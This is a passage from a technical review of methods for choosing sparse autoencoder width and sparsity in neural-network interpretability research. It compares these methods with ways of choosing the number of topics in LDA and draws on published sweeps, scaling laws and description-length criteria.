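The training budgets were less even, with 4 billion tokens for the narrowest SAEs and 8 billion for all the others in the suite. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao et al., 2025) reports that the number of tokens a TopK SAE needs to converge on GPT-2 Small grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6. By that rule, the suite's widest dictionary, which is 32 times as wide as the narrowest, needs about 8 times as many tokens, but it got only twice as many. With 50 latents active per token, the average latent was active about 12 million times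 during training in the narrowest dictionary and about 760,000 times in the widest. Too little training makes wide dictionaries look worse than they are. The simplest remedy is to train every width on as many tokens as the widest needs.

The learning rate also needs to be adjusted for width. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training converges is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so a 32-fold increase in width lowers that maximum by a factor of about 5.7. Lieberum and colleagues used one rate throughout.

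Each setting also needs several random seeds, because training starts from random directions and two runs at the same width give somewhat different results. If three runs with 16,000 latents differ from one another as much as they differ from the runs with 32,000, the sweep has not shown a difference between the two sizes. The same runs can later be used to check whether individual latents reappear across seeds.

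Finally, the analyst should hold out two sets of data, one for tuning settings such as L0 and one for the final comparison. Splitting the data by document is safer than splitting it by token. Lubana and colleagues found that earlier tokens predict much of a token's activation vector, so a test token from a training document is not really new.

### What a wrong L0 does to latents

Researchers have mostly treated the choice of L0 as a matter of preference, with fewer active latents giving simpler descriptions but worse reconstructions. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that L0 has a correct value, and that setting it too high or too low damages the latents themselves.

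They began with synthetic data containing five concepts with orthogonal directions. Each concept was present in 40 per cent of inputs, so an input contained two on average, and one concept tended to occur with each of the other four. They used BatchTopK SAEs, which keep the largest activations across a whole batch, so the average number of active latents per input (L0) can be a fraction. With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five directions. With an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four concepts each included a component of the first concept's direction, even though training started from the correct solution. When the first concept tended to be absent where the others were present, that component was negative. In a language model, this could add a small negative component of the "Harry Potter" direction to a latent for French poetry.

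A small example shows why training does this. Suppose that concepts A and B have directions at right angles and a strength of 1 when present. 40 per cent of inputs contain both, 20 per cent only A, 20 per cent only B and 20 per cent neither. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one at a time. If the latents point exactly along A and B, the squared error is 1 when both concepts are present and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.4. If the second latent instead points 38 degrees from B towards A, the error on inputs with only B rises to 0.38, but the error on inputs with both falls to 0.03, and the average drops to about 0.09. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it.

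A larger test had 50 concepts, of which 11 were present on average. SAEs with an L0 of 11 recovered every concept. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, yet the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary at the same L0. Choosing by reconstruction error would therefore have meant rejecting the correct dictionary. With an L0 of 18, some latents were also mixtures, but many were correct.

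Setting L0 too low was also harder to correct than setting it too high. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training with an L0 of 20 and lowered it to 11, the SAE still found the right directions, but when they started at 2 and raised it to 11, many latents stayed wrong. When tuning L0, it is therefore safer to start high and lower it.

Nobody knows the correct L0 for real language models, so they used sparse probing, which tests how well a classifier can recognise a labelled concept from a handful of latents. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b and ran more than 100 probing tasks. Performance peaked at an L0 around 200. Many publicly available SAEs, including some for large models, have an L0 below 100.

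Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a check that needs no labels, which is to average the absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. Latents that mix the same concepts have more similar directions, so a low average suggests little mixing. On the synthetic data, the average was lowest at the true L0. On the Llama model it had a clear minimum, but on one Gemma layer it was nearly flat over a wide range. They recommend the check mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low.

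The language-model results are weaker evidence than the synthetic ones. A peak in probing performance shows only which L0 suits the probing tasks, and the idea of a single "correct" L0 assumes a definite list of concepts, which is disputed. One value also may not suit every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents in a Gemma SAE seemed to have become purer while others had become more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, degraded less at high L0.

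### Three ways to set sparsity across widths

The best L0 also depends on the width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with only 25 latents on the 50 synthetic concepts. On average, 7.6 of the 25 most common concepts are present at once, and the latents were purest when L0 was near 7.6, although some hedging remained because the dictionary was too small. A sweep over widths therefore needs a rule for setting the sparsity at each width.

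One option is to hold L0 fixed, which is easy with TopK, so that every dictionary describes an input with the same number of latents. But in the synthetic example, an L0 of 7.6 suits 25 latents and is too low for 50. At that value, the larger dictionary would be full of mixtures even though it is the right size. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries may have the same problem, because their L0 is nearly constant.

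Another option is to hold the penalty fixed at every width, as Lieberum and colleagues did. Their loss adds a penalty λ for each active latent, and they scaled the activation vectors to an average squared length of 1. At λ = 0.0006, activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.06 per cent of that average. L0 can change with width, but nothing ensures that it reaches the best value. With this penalty, the SAEs for the larger Gemma model had an L0 of roughly 50 across the suite, so the result was close to a fixed-L0 comparison.

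The third option is to tune L0 separately at each width and compare the best dictionaries. This is the fairest of the three but takes the most compute. Six widths, five values of L0 and three seeds require 90 runs. The outcome depends on what the analyst tunes for. Gao and colleagues found that raising L0 improved probing up to a point but made latents harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens. An L0 tuned for probing may therefore be too high for someone who wants latents that are easy to label.

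A full grid of widths and L0 values includes the fixed-L0 comparison, so the analyst can check whether both lead to the same choice of width. If there isn't enough compute for a full grid, two L0 values at each width will still show whether the ranking of widths depends on sparsity.

### How the prior changes the effect of K

LDA has a similar interaction between the number of topics and another setting. The Dirichlet prior on a document's topic mix works like a supply of imaginary words added to the real ones. If nₖ of a document's N words belong to topic k, the model expects the next word to come from that topic with probability

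(nₖ + αmₖ) / (N + α).

Here α is the total number of imaginary words the prior adds to a document, and mₖ is the share that goes to topic k. Raising the number of topics, K, strengthens the prior if the number of imaginary words per topic stays fixed. If each topic gets 0.1 imaginary words, α is 5 with 50 topics and 50 with 500. In a document of 100 real words, the imaginary words' share of the total then rises from about 5 to 33 per cent.

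The prior's division of the imaginary words among topics also matters. A symmetric prior gives every topic the same share, as if all themes were equally common. In real collections, a few themes appear in most documents and many others are rare. When K is large, a symmetric prior tends to favour splitting a common theme among several similar topics. An asymmetric prior lets some topics be common and others rare, so surplus topics can stay almost unused.

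Wallach, Mimno and McCallum (2009) compared these priors in *Rethinking LDA* and found that an asymmetric prior on the topic mixes made models substantially more robust to changes in the number of topics. Fitting the prior's shares to the data added negligible computation. An asymmetric prior on the words within topics brought no real benefit. Wallach explains the intuition in her 2009 conference slides, *topic modeling*: topics should be as distinct as possible, and an asymmetric prior on their words makes them more alike.

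An analyst who had tried large values of K only with a symmetric prior could easily have blamed K for damage that the prior had caused. Similarly, an analyst who sweeps SAE widths at one low L0 risks blaming width for damage that the low L0 caused. LDA can learn its prior from the data, but the analyst has to set the L0 of a TopK SAE. JumpReLU SAEs came closer to learning L0 from the data in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests, where L0 stayed near the correct value of 11 over a wide range of penalty weights.

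### Dead latents and how to revive them

In a TopK SAE, a latent that is never among the k largest has no effect on the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the reconstruction error and can stay inactive permanently. The problem grows with width. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of latents die without countermeasures, and they cite an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were live.

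They used two remedies. The first is to start each latent's encoder row parallel to its decoder direction. The second is an auxiliary loss, which gives dead latents a job of their own. After the live latents have produced the reconstruction x̂, an error e = x − x̂ remains. The SAE takes the dead latents that respond most strongly to the input, typically 512 of them, and uses them to build an estimate ê of this error. Training then minimizes

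‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²,

where α is a small weight, typically 1/32 (and unrelated to the α of the Dirichlet prior). The second term turns dead latents towards whatever the live ones have missed, until some respond strongly enough to enter the main reconstruction. It adds about 10 per cent to the computing cost. With both remedies, only 7 per cent of the latents in a 16-million-latent SAE for GPT-4 were dead.

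A sweep should therefore use the same remedies at every width and report the number of live latents beside the nominal size. That number depends on how many tokens are checked. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. If activations occur independently, a latent that activates once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37 per cent chance of being counted as dead. With 20 million tokens, about the amount Lieberum and colleagues used to measure how often latents activate, the chance falls to 13.5 per cent. Live latents are not necessarily useful, since a revived one may only be fitting noise that the others left behind.

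### A sweep in which most of the added width went unused

Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) illustrate the gap between nominal and live size in *ELROND*, which studies what an image generator can produce from a single prompt, such as "A picture of a monster". They take pairs of images made from the same prompt and calculate how the prompt's internal vector would have to change to move one image towards the other. An SAE then breaks these changes, called gradients, into separate directions. For the concept "monster", they train SAEs of six sizes on the same 50,000 gradients, with 32 active latents each time, and count every latent that is active for at least one gradient.

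| Dictionary size | Live latents | Share live |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54.4% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27.4% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 19.9% |
| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14.1% |

The dictionary grew 32-fold, but the number of live latents grew about 6-fold. That increase equals about 12 per cent of the 63,488 latents added between the smallest and largest sizes. Skierś and colleagues conclude that most of the extra capacity goes unused, and they chose 2,048 latents as the most efficient size.

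But the live count had not levelled off. Each doubling of the dictionary raised it by 41 to 49 per cent, and the last doubling added 2,705 live latents, more than the total number of latents in the smallest dictionary. The table therefore gives no sign that the largest dictionary had found every learnable direction in the gradients.

The low shares may also reflect how the SAEs were trained. The largest dictionary had 65,536 latents but only 50,000 gradients to train on. With 32 active latents per gradient, that gives 1.6 million activations, or about 24 per latent. The loss Skierś and colleagues give is the reconstruction error alone, with no auxiliary term to revive dead latents. More gradients and an auxiliary loss might have brought many more latents into use, so we cannot tell from the table whether the data lacked structure or the training failed.

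### Three reasons for choosing a width

Skierś and colleagues chose a dictionary size of 2,048, the smallest they tried. The share of live latents fell with each increase in size, so a rule that favours a high share will pick the smallest size tried, whatever that is. At 2,048, the share also varied by concept, from about 70 per cent for monsters to 92 per cent for cars.

In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) trained SAEs on networks that outline tumours and other structures in brain scans, and compared dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as large as the activation vector. The smallest gave broad latents that were hard to interpret, and the largest had many more dead latents. They chose 16 times as the best balance of reconstruction, live latents and interpretability, but did not say how they weighed these criteria. They also treated splitting inconsistently, because they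 associated it with purer latents in the main text but gave too much of it as a reason against the largest dictionary in the appendix.

The third study, *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026), concerns implicit neural representations, small networks that store an image by turning a point's coordinates into its colour. Its sweep was the most thorough of the three, testing each of four widths from 1,024 to 8,192 latents with five values of L0 from 4 to 128. Reconstruction hardly improved beyond 2,048 latents, but the researchers chose 4,096, with an L0 of 32, mainly because latents in wider dictionaries were active over a smaller part of the image.

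That criterion depends almost entirely on dictionary size. If 32 of n latents are active at every point, the average latent is active at a fraction 32/n of the points, which is 3.1 per cent for 1,024 latents and 0.8 per cent for 4,096. The fraction shrinks as the dictionary grows, whatever the latents represent. Excluding dead latents from the average changes this only if the number of live latents stops growing. The fraction would be smaller still at 8,192, so the criterion does not explain stopping at 4,096.

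Live counts need checking again after the sweep. In the same study, at least 85 per cent of latents were live in every layer at the chosen setting during the sweep. But in the SAEs used for the main analysis, only 26 to 41 per cent were live in the two deepest layers of one type of network.

All three studies settled on 32 active latents, but only the sweep on implicit neural representations varied that number along with the width. In the other two, some of the apparent effect of width could arise because 32 active latents suited one width better than another.

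## Measuring fit on held-out data and charging for size

Once the dictionaries in a sweep have had comparable training, the obvious way to rank them is by how well they fit held-out data, which is data not used in training. Analysts have long chosen the number of topics, K, in topic models this way, but the score often keeps improving after K exceeds the number of topics in the texts. SAE reconstruction error has the same weakness. One response is to penalize size by counting the bits needed to send the data with a given dictionary.

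### Perplexity and the choice of K

Held-out likelihood is the probability that a fitted topic model assigns to documents it has not seen. Analysts usually report it as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−Σ ln p(w_d) / Σ N_d)

Here p(w_d) is the probability of all the words in held-out document d, N_d is its number of words, and both sums run over the held-out documents. A model that gave every word a probability of 0.019, the value for "court" in the earlier example of sport and law, would have a perplexity of 1/0.019, or about 53. That is as uncertain as a choice among 53 equally likely words, so a lower perplexity is better.

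Computing p(w_d) exactly means summing the probabilities of every way of assigning the document's words to topics. For 100 words and 50 topics, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ ways. *A 'Gibbs-Newton' Technique for Enhanced Inference of Multivariate Polya Parameters* (2015) calls the calculation intractable for this reason, so analysts approximate it. In document completion, they estimate a document's topic mix from some of its words and score the model on the rest, so a model with many topics can't tailor the mix to the words it has to predict. *Learning Representations of Social Media Users* (2018) uses a version that shuffles each document's words and holds out every other one.

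The analyst chooses K by fitting models over a range of values and plotting perplexity against K. In principle the curve falls while new topics capture real structure and rises once they fit noise, but in practice it may never rise. In simulations with five true topics, *Multiscale Analysis of Count Data through Topic Alignment* (2021) found that test perplexity did not increase beyond K = 5, although the curve usually had a bend, or elbow, there.

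Many analysts therefore look for the point where the curve levels off. *Transitions in climate and energy discourse between Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy* (2015) averages perplexity over 10 test sets and chooses about 20 topics for texts about Sandy, but 280 to 300 for texts about Katrina. *Semantic Analysis of Traffic Camera Data* (2019) uses a rule instead of judging by eye. It measures how fast perplexity changes with K on 50 random splits of the data, then takes the smallest K at which the rate is within one standard deviation of zero, which was 20. But the standard deviation shrinks as the test set grows, so the same rule can select a larger K when there is more test data.

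The review *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) reports that perplexity often overestimates K in simulations and that no method of choosing K is best on every data set.

### Tests on texts with known topics

Lancichinetti, Sirer and colleagues (2014), in *A high-reproducibility and high-accuracy method for automated topic classification*, found that choosing K by held-out likelihood gave too many topics even on very easy data. They generated documents of 100 words, each written in one of ten languages that had no words in common, so the correct number of topics was ten. In one collection all ten languages were equally common. In another, two languages had 30 per cent of the documents each and the other eight had 5 per cent each. They also collected 23,838 titles and abstracts from six journals in different disciplines, for which the same procedure suggested 20 to 30 topics. Six is only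 a rough estimate of the correct number here, since one journal can cover several subjects.

Part of the cause is that LDA tends to find topics of similar size. When Lancichinetti and colleagues set K to six for the journals, LDA split the large journals and merged the small ones. At the higher K, it separated the small journals but split the large ones further. The extra topics were therefore useful, because the fitting procedure could not isolate the small topics without them.

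A simpler case, with three languages of 20 words each and documents of 10 words, shows why likelihood does so little to prevent this. A wrong model splits English into two "dialects" and merges French with Spanish. The dialects fit chance differences in word use, which raises the log-likelihood by up to 0.48 nats per English document. Merging the other two languages lowers it by 10 ln 2, or about 6.9 nats, per French or Spanish document. If more than about 94 per cent of the documents are English, the wrong model has the higher likelihood. An asymmetric prior on the topic mixes removes this problem in principle, and so do longer documents. But the right model's log-likelihood is still only about 2 per cent better when the merged languages make up a fifth of the collection and each language has 1,000 words. Standard fitting found the right model in only about 20 per cent of runs when the languages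 were equally common, and in about 2 per cent when they were not.

An SAE that uses several latents for each common concept could have a similar problem. It might need far more latents than there are concepts before it represents the rare ones.

In *Choosing the Number of Topics in LDA Models*, Bystrov, Naboka-Krell and colleagues (2022) compared four other criteria in a larger simulation. They fitted LDA to three real collections, removed topics that were too similar, and generated 500 artificial collections for each real one from the remaining topics. The artificial documents had the same lengths and topic mixes as the real ones. The table gives the average K each criterion selected.

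| | 704 long articles | 11,387 abstracts | 50,000 news items |
|---|---|---|---|
| True K | 38 | 12 | 70 |
| Range tested | 18–58 | 2–32 | 50–90 |
| Singular BIC | 40.2 | 12.3 | 65.4 |
| Lowest similarity between topics | 53.4 | 9.4 | 63.5 |
| Highest coherence of top words | 47.9 | 2.0 | 79.5 |
| OpTop | 55.8 | 31.7 | 88.0 |

OpTop compares the word frequencies that the model predicts with the actual ones and has no penalty for extra topics. It selected a number almost at the top of the range every time. On the abstracts, its models contained all 12 true topics, but only 38 per cent of their topics matched a true one. Coherence selected only two topics there, both real, and missed the other ten. The singular BIC, a corrected version of BIC for models such as mixtures, was the most accurate on the articles and abstracts. It was about level with topic similarity on the news items, where it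 selected too few topics.

Bystrov and colleagues did not include perplexity in their comparison. Their data also came from LDA, with the most easily confused topics removed, so a penalized criterion should do well on it. Real text does not follow LDA exactly, so the number of topics the criterion selects could grow with the size of the collection, as the number of components does for misspecified mixtures.

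### Measures of fit for sparse autoencoders

An SAE's squared error depends on the scale of the activations, so Gao and colleagues divide it by the error from always predicting the average vector. One minus this normalized error is the explained variance.

Holding out data is a weaker test for an SAE than for a topic model. In document completion, a topic model has to predict words it has not seen, whereas an SAE's encoder reads the whole held-out vector before the decoder reconstructs it. The test can show whether the dictionary suits new data, but a wider dictionary still has the advantage of more possible codes on that data.

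Another measure puts the reconstruction back into the language model and checks how well the model still predicts the next token. The result is often given as the share of loss recovered:

(loss with activations removed − loss with SAE) / (loss with activations removed − original loss)

Suppose the original loss is 3.0 and the SAE raises it to 3.5. If replacing the activations with zeros gives a loss of 13, the SAE has recovered 95 per cent of the loss. If replacing them with their average gives a loss of 8, the same SAE has recovered 90 per cent by that baseline. Leask and colleagues report both versions, and their smallest GPT-2 dictionary scores 91.5 per cent against zeros and 87.6 per cent against the average.

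An SAE can recover a high percentage of a model's loss and still seriously damage its predictions. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2 per cent of GPT-4's loss against the zero baseline, but with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's training compute. They prefer to report this equivalent compute, which is easier to interpret.

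### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that predicts error from the resources used. For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the normalized error depends on the width n and the number of active latents k as

L(n, k) = A(k) · n^(−α(k)) + B(k).

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows. B(k) is the error that remains however large the dictionary is, though it falls as k rises. With the published coefficients and k = 50, A is about 1.68, α is 0.18 and B is 0.19. Going from 16,384 to 32,768 latents then lowers the predicted error from 0.480 to 0.446. Each doubling cuts the first term by about 12 per cent, so halving it takes about 46 times as many latents. With k = 256, α rises to 0.25 and each doubling cuts the first term by 16 per cent. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error.

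In this formula, the error never rises again as the dictionary gets wider, so the formula gives no best size. Gao and colleagues consider it unfair to compare errors across widths, because a larger dictionary lets more information through even when the number of active latents stays the same.

The coefficients also differ between layers of the same model. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted width curves to 844 Gemma Scope SAEs, covering all 68 layers of two models. Extra width helped less in the middle layers. Five-sixths of the way through the model, the depth Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4, the exponent was within about 0.03 of theirs. Training budgets in Gemma Scope varied with width, so these curves describe the released SAEs rather than fully trained ones.

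To look for a cause, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds, which are smooth surfaces such as a circle or a bent sheet. On all but the simplest surfaces, the number of dimensions mainly determined how quickly error fell with width. Curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest width tested. A sum of a few straight directions approximates a curved surface poorly, however many concepts there are, so an error curve can flatten before a dictionary has found every concept.

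Conversely, error can fall steadily while the dictionary finds few new concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) treats training as deciding how many latents to give each concept. If every concept needs exactly one latent, the best dictionary of size N covers the N most common concepts. When the frequency of the i-th most common concept is proportional to 1/i^(1+a), the remaining loss falls as N^(−a).

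Now suppose that each concept is a manifold, such as a circle of directions, and that the error on a concept with n latents falls as n^(−b). If b is smaller than a, covering common manifolds more finely reduces the loss more than finding rare concepts does. The loss still follows a power law, but the number of concepts found grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.1, 100 times as many latents find about 29 times as many concepts. In one of Michaud and colleagues' simulations, a single common manifold took up so many latents that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million concepts.

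They could not establish whether real SAEs behave this way. On artificial manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the origin, the loss levelled off after a few latents, which would leave the rest free for other concepts. So the loss can follow a smooth scaling law whether the latents added to a larger dictionary continue to represent new concepts or mostly refine existing ones.

### Eight dictionaries and a movable elbow

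Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries are a good test of how informative an error curve is. All eight were trained on 300 million tokens with the same sparsity penalty. The percentage decreases in the table are calculated from the published errors, and the last column uses the average activation as its baseline.

| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Fall from previous size | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
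| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 | – | 87.6% |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 | 18.4% | 91.5% |
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 | 14.9% | 93.7% |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 | 13.8% | 94.9% |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 | 10.4% | 95.8% |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 | 8.9% | 96.3% |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 | 9.0% | 96.7% |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 | 5.8% | 97.0% |

The error keeps falling as the dictionary grows, by 58 per cent overall, and the share of loss recovered rises at every step. The gains shrink partly because there is less left to capture, but training length also matters. By Gao and colleagues' rule for GPT-2, the widest dictionary needs about 18 times as many training tokens as the narrowest, but both were trained on the same number. Some of the large early gains also come from the rise in L0 from 35 to 42.

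If the curve has no minimum, an analyst might look for an elbow, as with perplexity. A common rule is to draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and pick the point furthest below it. This rule selects 12,288 latents if the horizontal axis is linear and 6,144 if it is logarithmic. If the sweep had stopped at 12,288, the rule would have selected 3,072 on either axis.

The ordinary axis creates much of the bend. The dictionary with 12,288 latents is only 12 per cent of the way along it, but 80 per cent of the total fall in error has happened by that point. Even a pure power law, in which every doubling brings the same percentage gain and no size is special, has a sharp bend when drawn this way. An elbow is a reasonable place to stop if the analyst has decided beforehand what gain would justify a doubling. With a threshold of 10 per cent, for instance, the analyst would stop the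 GPT-2 sweep at 12,288 latents, a size that depends as much on the threshold as on the network.

### Counting the bits in a description

Description length gives a less arbitrary way to penalize size. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) treat an SAE as a code for transmitting a network's activations. The sender transmits the decoder once, then specifies which latents are active on each token and how strongly. The best SAE needs the fewest bits to get the error below a chosen tolerance. This applies the minimum description length principle, an older rule for choosing statistical models by how well they compress data.

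Picking out one latent from a dictionary of D takes log₂ D bits. If each activation value takes B bits, a token costs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂ D) bits.

This is an upper bound, partly because the order in which the sender lists the latents does not matter. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per value, sending the active latents and their values takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 entries of the activation vector directly, at 7 bits each, would take 5,376 bits but would avoid the SAE's reconstruction error.

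Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the opposite extreme, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. They calculate its description length as 13,993 bits, but they get this by multiplying the 1,999 bits that identify the latent by the 7 bits for its value. Their formula adds the two, which gives about 2,006 bits. The extreme dictionary still needs more bits than the ordinary SAE, but the difference is much smaller than they report.

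The formula penalizes both L0 and width, whereas a sparsity penalty applies only to activity. Peng and colleagues use "description length" to mean only the number of active latents, which leaves out the information needed to identify which ones are active.

A more exact count uses how often each latent is active. Signalling whether a latent with frequency p is active takes H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits on average. Ayonrinde and colleagues use this to decide when to include a latent for a combination, such as "blue square". Suppose that "blue" and "square" each occur in 10 per cent of inputs. Two separate latents take 2 × H(0.1), or 0.938 bits. The alternative is to use three latents, for blue things that are not square, square things that are not blue, and blue squares. If the concepts are independent, the three latents take 0.954 bits, so two are better. If half of all blue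 things are square, the three take only 0.859 bits, so including the combination is better. An L0 penalty would be lower with the combination in both cases.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the criterion on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, using SAEs with different widths and L0 values but the same test error. Here the description length did have a minimum. The latents of the SAE at that minimum looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. Narrower SAEs had small fragments of digits, and wider ones had latents close to whole digits from the dataset. The result is encouraging, but the images are simple, and the researchers judged the latents by eye.

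### Why the charge for width is small

With 7 bits per value, the formula gives about 584 bits per token for the smallest GPT-2 dictionary and 1,035 for the largest. These bit counts, and the others for GPT-2 below, are calculated from the published widths, errors and L0 values, not measured by Leask and colleagues. The smallest dictionary has more than twice the error of the largest, so its lower bit count does not show that it is best. A fair comparison would require retraining the larger dictionaries with fewer active latents until their errors match those of the smaller ones.

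Each doubling of the width adds one bit per active latent, or about 43 bits per token for most of these dictionaries. With 16,384 latents, it takes 14 bits to identify an active latent and 7 to encode its value. Doubling the width raises that total from 21 to 22 bits, so it shortens the code for each token if L0 can fall by more than 4.5 per cent without increasing the error.

Gao and colleagues' scaling law suggests that L0 can fall much further. By their formula, a dictionary with 32,768 latents and about 37 active has the same error as one with 16,384 latents and 64 active, while the description length drops from 1,344 bits to about 800. This is only a rough calculation for GPT-4, and the trend cannot continue for many doublings, since they fitted the law to SAEs with at least 32 active latents. But within the range they studied, a larger dictionary would give a shorter description, so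 any minimum probably lies beyond that range.

Counting the bits needed to send the dictionary itself hardly changes this. The largest GPT-2 decoder has 98,304 × 768 numbers, which take about 604 million bits at 8 bits each. Spread over 300 million training tokens, that is about 2 bits per token. With only 1 million tokens, the same decoder would add 604 bits per token, which would matter a great deal. Counting these bits therefore favours larger dictionaries as the amount of data grows, much as BIC does.

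A size penalty built into training has the same problem. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* interprets its penalty on dictionary entries as the bits needed to add each entry to the model. But the error term adds up over all the data and this penalty does not, so the penalty becomes relatively smaller as the data grows.

### Comparing dictionaries made of blocks

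In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used description length to compare different kinds of dictionary whose directions come in blocks. All the directions in a block switch on or off together, so one block can represent a whole manifold. They trained three designs on DINOv3, a vision model, in 288 configurations with blocks of 1 to 32 directions. Reconstruction improved with more blocks, larger blocks and more active blocks, so they could not use reconstruction quality to choose the best configuration.

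Their count adds up the bits needed to name the active blocks, give the values inside them, encode the remaining error, and describe the dictionary. Including the remaining error brings every configuration to the same final accuracy without retraining. Blocks save the most bits on naming, since picking 16 blocks out of 4,096 takes about 148 bits, whereas picking 48 single latents out of 12,288 takes about 449.

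When the directions inside each block were perpendicular, blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest description at every width and sparsity. In another design, the best size was between one and three. A block of one direction is close to an ordinary SAE latent, so the advantage of blocks was less clear there. The minima were also shallow, and Fel and colleagues trust the general preference for moderate blocks more than any particular size.

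A rough version of the same count shows that it can distinguish only weakly between widths. Suppose the GPT-2 dictionaries' remaining error is spread evenly over the 768 entries of the activation vector, and the tolerance is much smaller than this error. Halving the error then saves half a bit per entry, or 384 bits per token. Under these assumptions, the best of the eight sizes is 49,152 latents, but its total is only about 74 bits below the smallest dictionary's and about 46 bits below the largest's. About 35 of those 46 bits come from a small difference in L0 (42.4 against 43.9). A looser tolerance would reduce the savings from lower error and so favour smaller dictionaries.

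The tolerance therefore affects the choice of size, and it depends on what the activations will be used for. Fel and colleagues rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely and measured the effect on three tasks. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until the explained variance fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an explained variance of about 0.9 to keep 95 per cent of its accuracy.

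Even with a sensible tolerance, people may not be able to understand a short description. Ayonrinde and colleagues also require each latent to make sense independently of the others, but by their definition any SAE with a linear decoder meets this requirement, so it cannot help to choose between widths. Squared error also weights all directions in the activation vector equally, although the network may rely on some much more than others. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to be set in terms of the language model's loss instead, which would address this.

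The count also leaves out the work of interpreting the dictionary. If a latent is active on one token in 1,000, signalling whether it is active takes about 0.011 bits per token, but someone still has to work out what the latent means. The largest GPT-2 dictionary has 128 times as many latents to label as the smallest.

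## Finding what a larger dictionary adds

Extra latents can reduce reconstruction error either by representing new concepts or by refining familiar ones. To find out which they do, researchers have moved individual latents between dictionaries, searched for latents that match known concepts, and modelled how training divides latents among concepts.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues compare dictionaries with a procedure they call stitching. They take a latent from a larger dictionary, keep its encoder row and decoder direction, and add its contribution to the smaller dictionary's reconstruction. If the squared error falls, they call the latent novel, because it supplies information the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, they call it a reconstruction latent, because the smaller dictionary already covered that information and the reconstruction now counts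 it twice.

A short calculation shows roughly where the boundary lies. Let e be the error vector that the smaller dictionary leaves on an input. Let the inserted latent have activation s and a decoder direction w of length 1. The insertion changes the squared error by

s² − 2s(e · w).

The error therefore falls only if e · w, the component of the error along w, is larger than s/2. Suppose the input contains only the latent's concept, with strength s, and the smaller dictionary approximates it with its nearest direction, whose cosine similarity to w is ρ. The best approximation leaves e · w = s(1 − ρ²), so inserting the latent reduces the error if ρ² is below one half, that is, if ρ is below about 0.71.

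Testing every combination of latents would take too much computing, so Leask and colleagues use cosine similarity as a shortcut. For each latent in the larger dictionary, they find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. For GPT-2, they class the latent as novel if that similarity is below 0.7. In an earlier post about the same experiment, Bussmann and Leask write that they chose this threshold "somewhat arbitrarily", near the point where insertions went from mostly lowering the error to mostly raising it.

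They inserted each latent from the 1,536-latent dictionary into the 768-latent one, one at a time. In the larger dictionary, 657 latents had no match above 0.7 in the smaller one.

| Similarity to closest latent in the smaller dictionary | Insertion lowers error | Insertion raises error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 or less | 628 | 29 |
| More than 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

Almost all latents without a close match lowered the error, but so did 32 per cent of those with one. As a result, 43 per cent of the larger dictionary counts as novel by the threshold, but 59 per cent does by the effect on error, for which the threshold is a proxy. When Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of equal size, 94 per cent of latents had a match above 0.7, so about 6 of the 43 percentage points could come from differences between training runs rather than from the larger size.

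One of the 657 latents activates on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary respond to words such as "suggest" and "note", to "surely" and "no doubt", and to "protect" and "security". Their similarities to it are only 0.30 to 0.35. The smaller dictionary, which has no latent for the phrase, has a squared error 0.589 higher on tokens where this latent is active than on other tokens. The larger dictionary's error is also higher on those tokens, but by about half as much (0.293).

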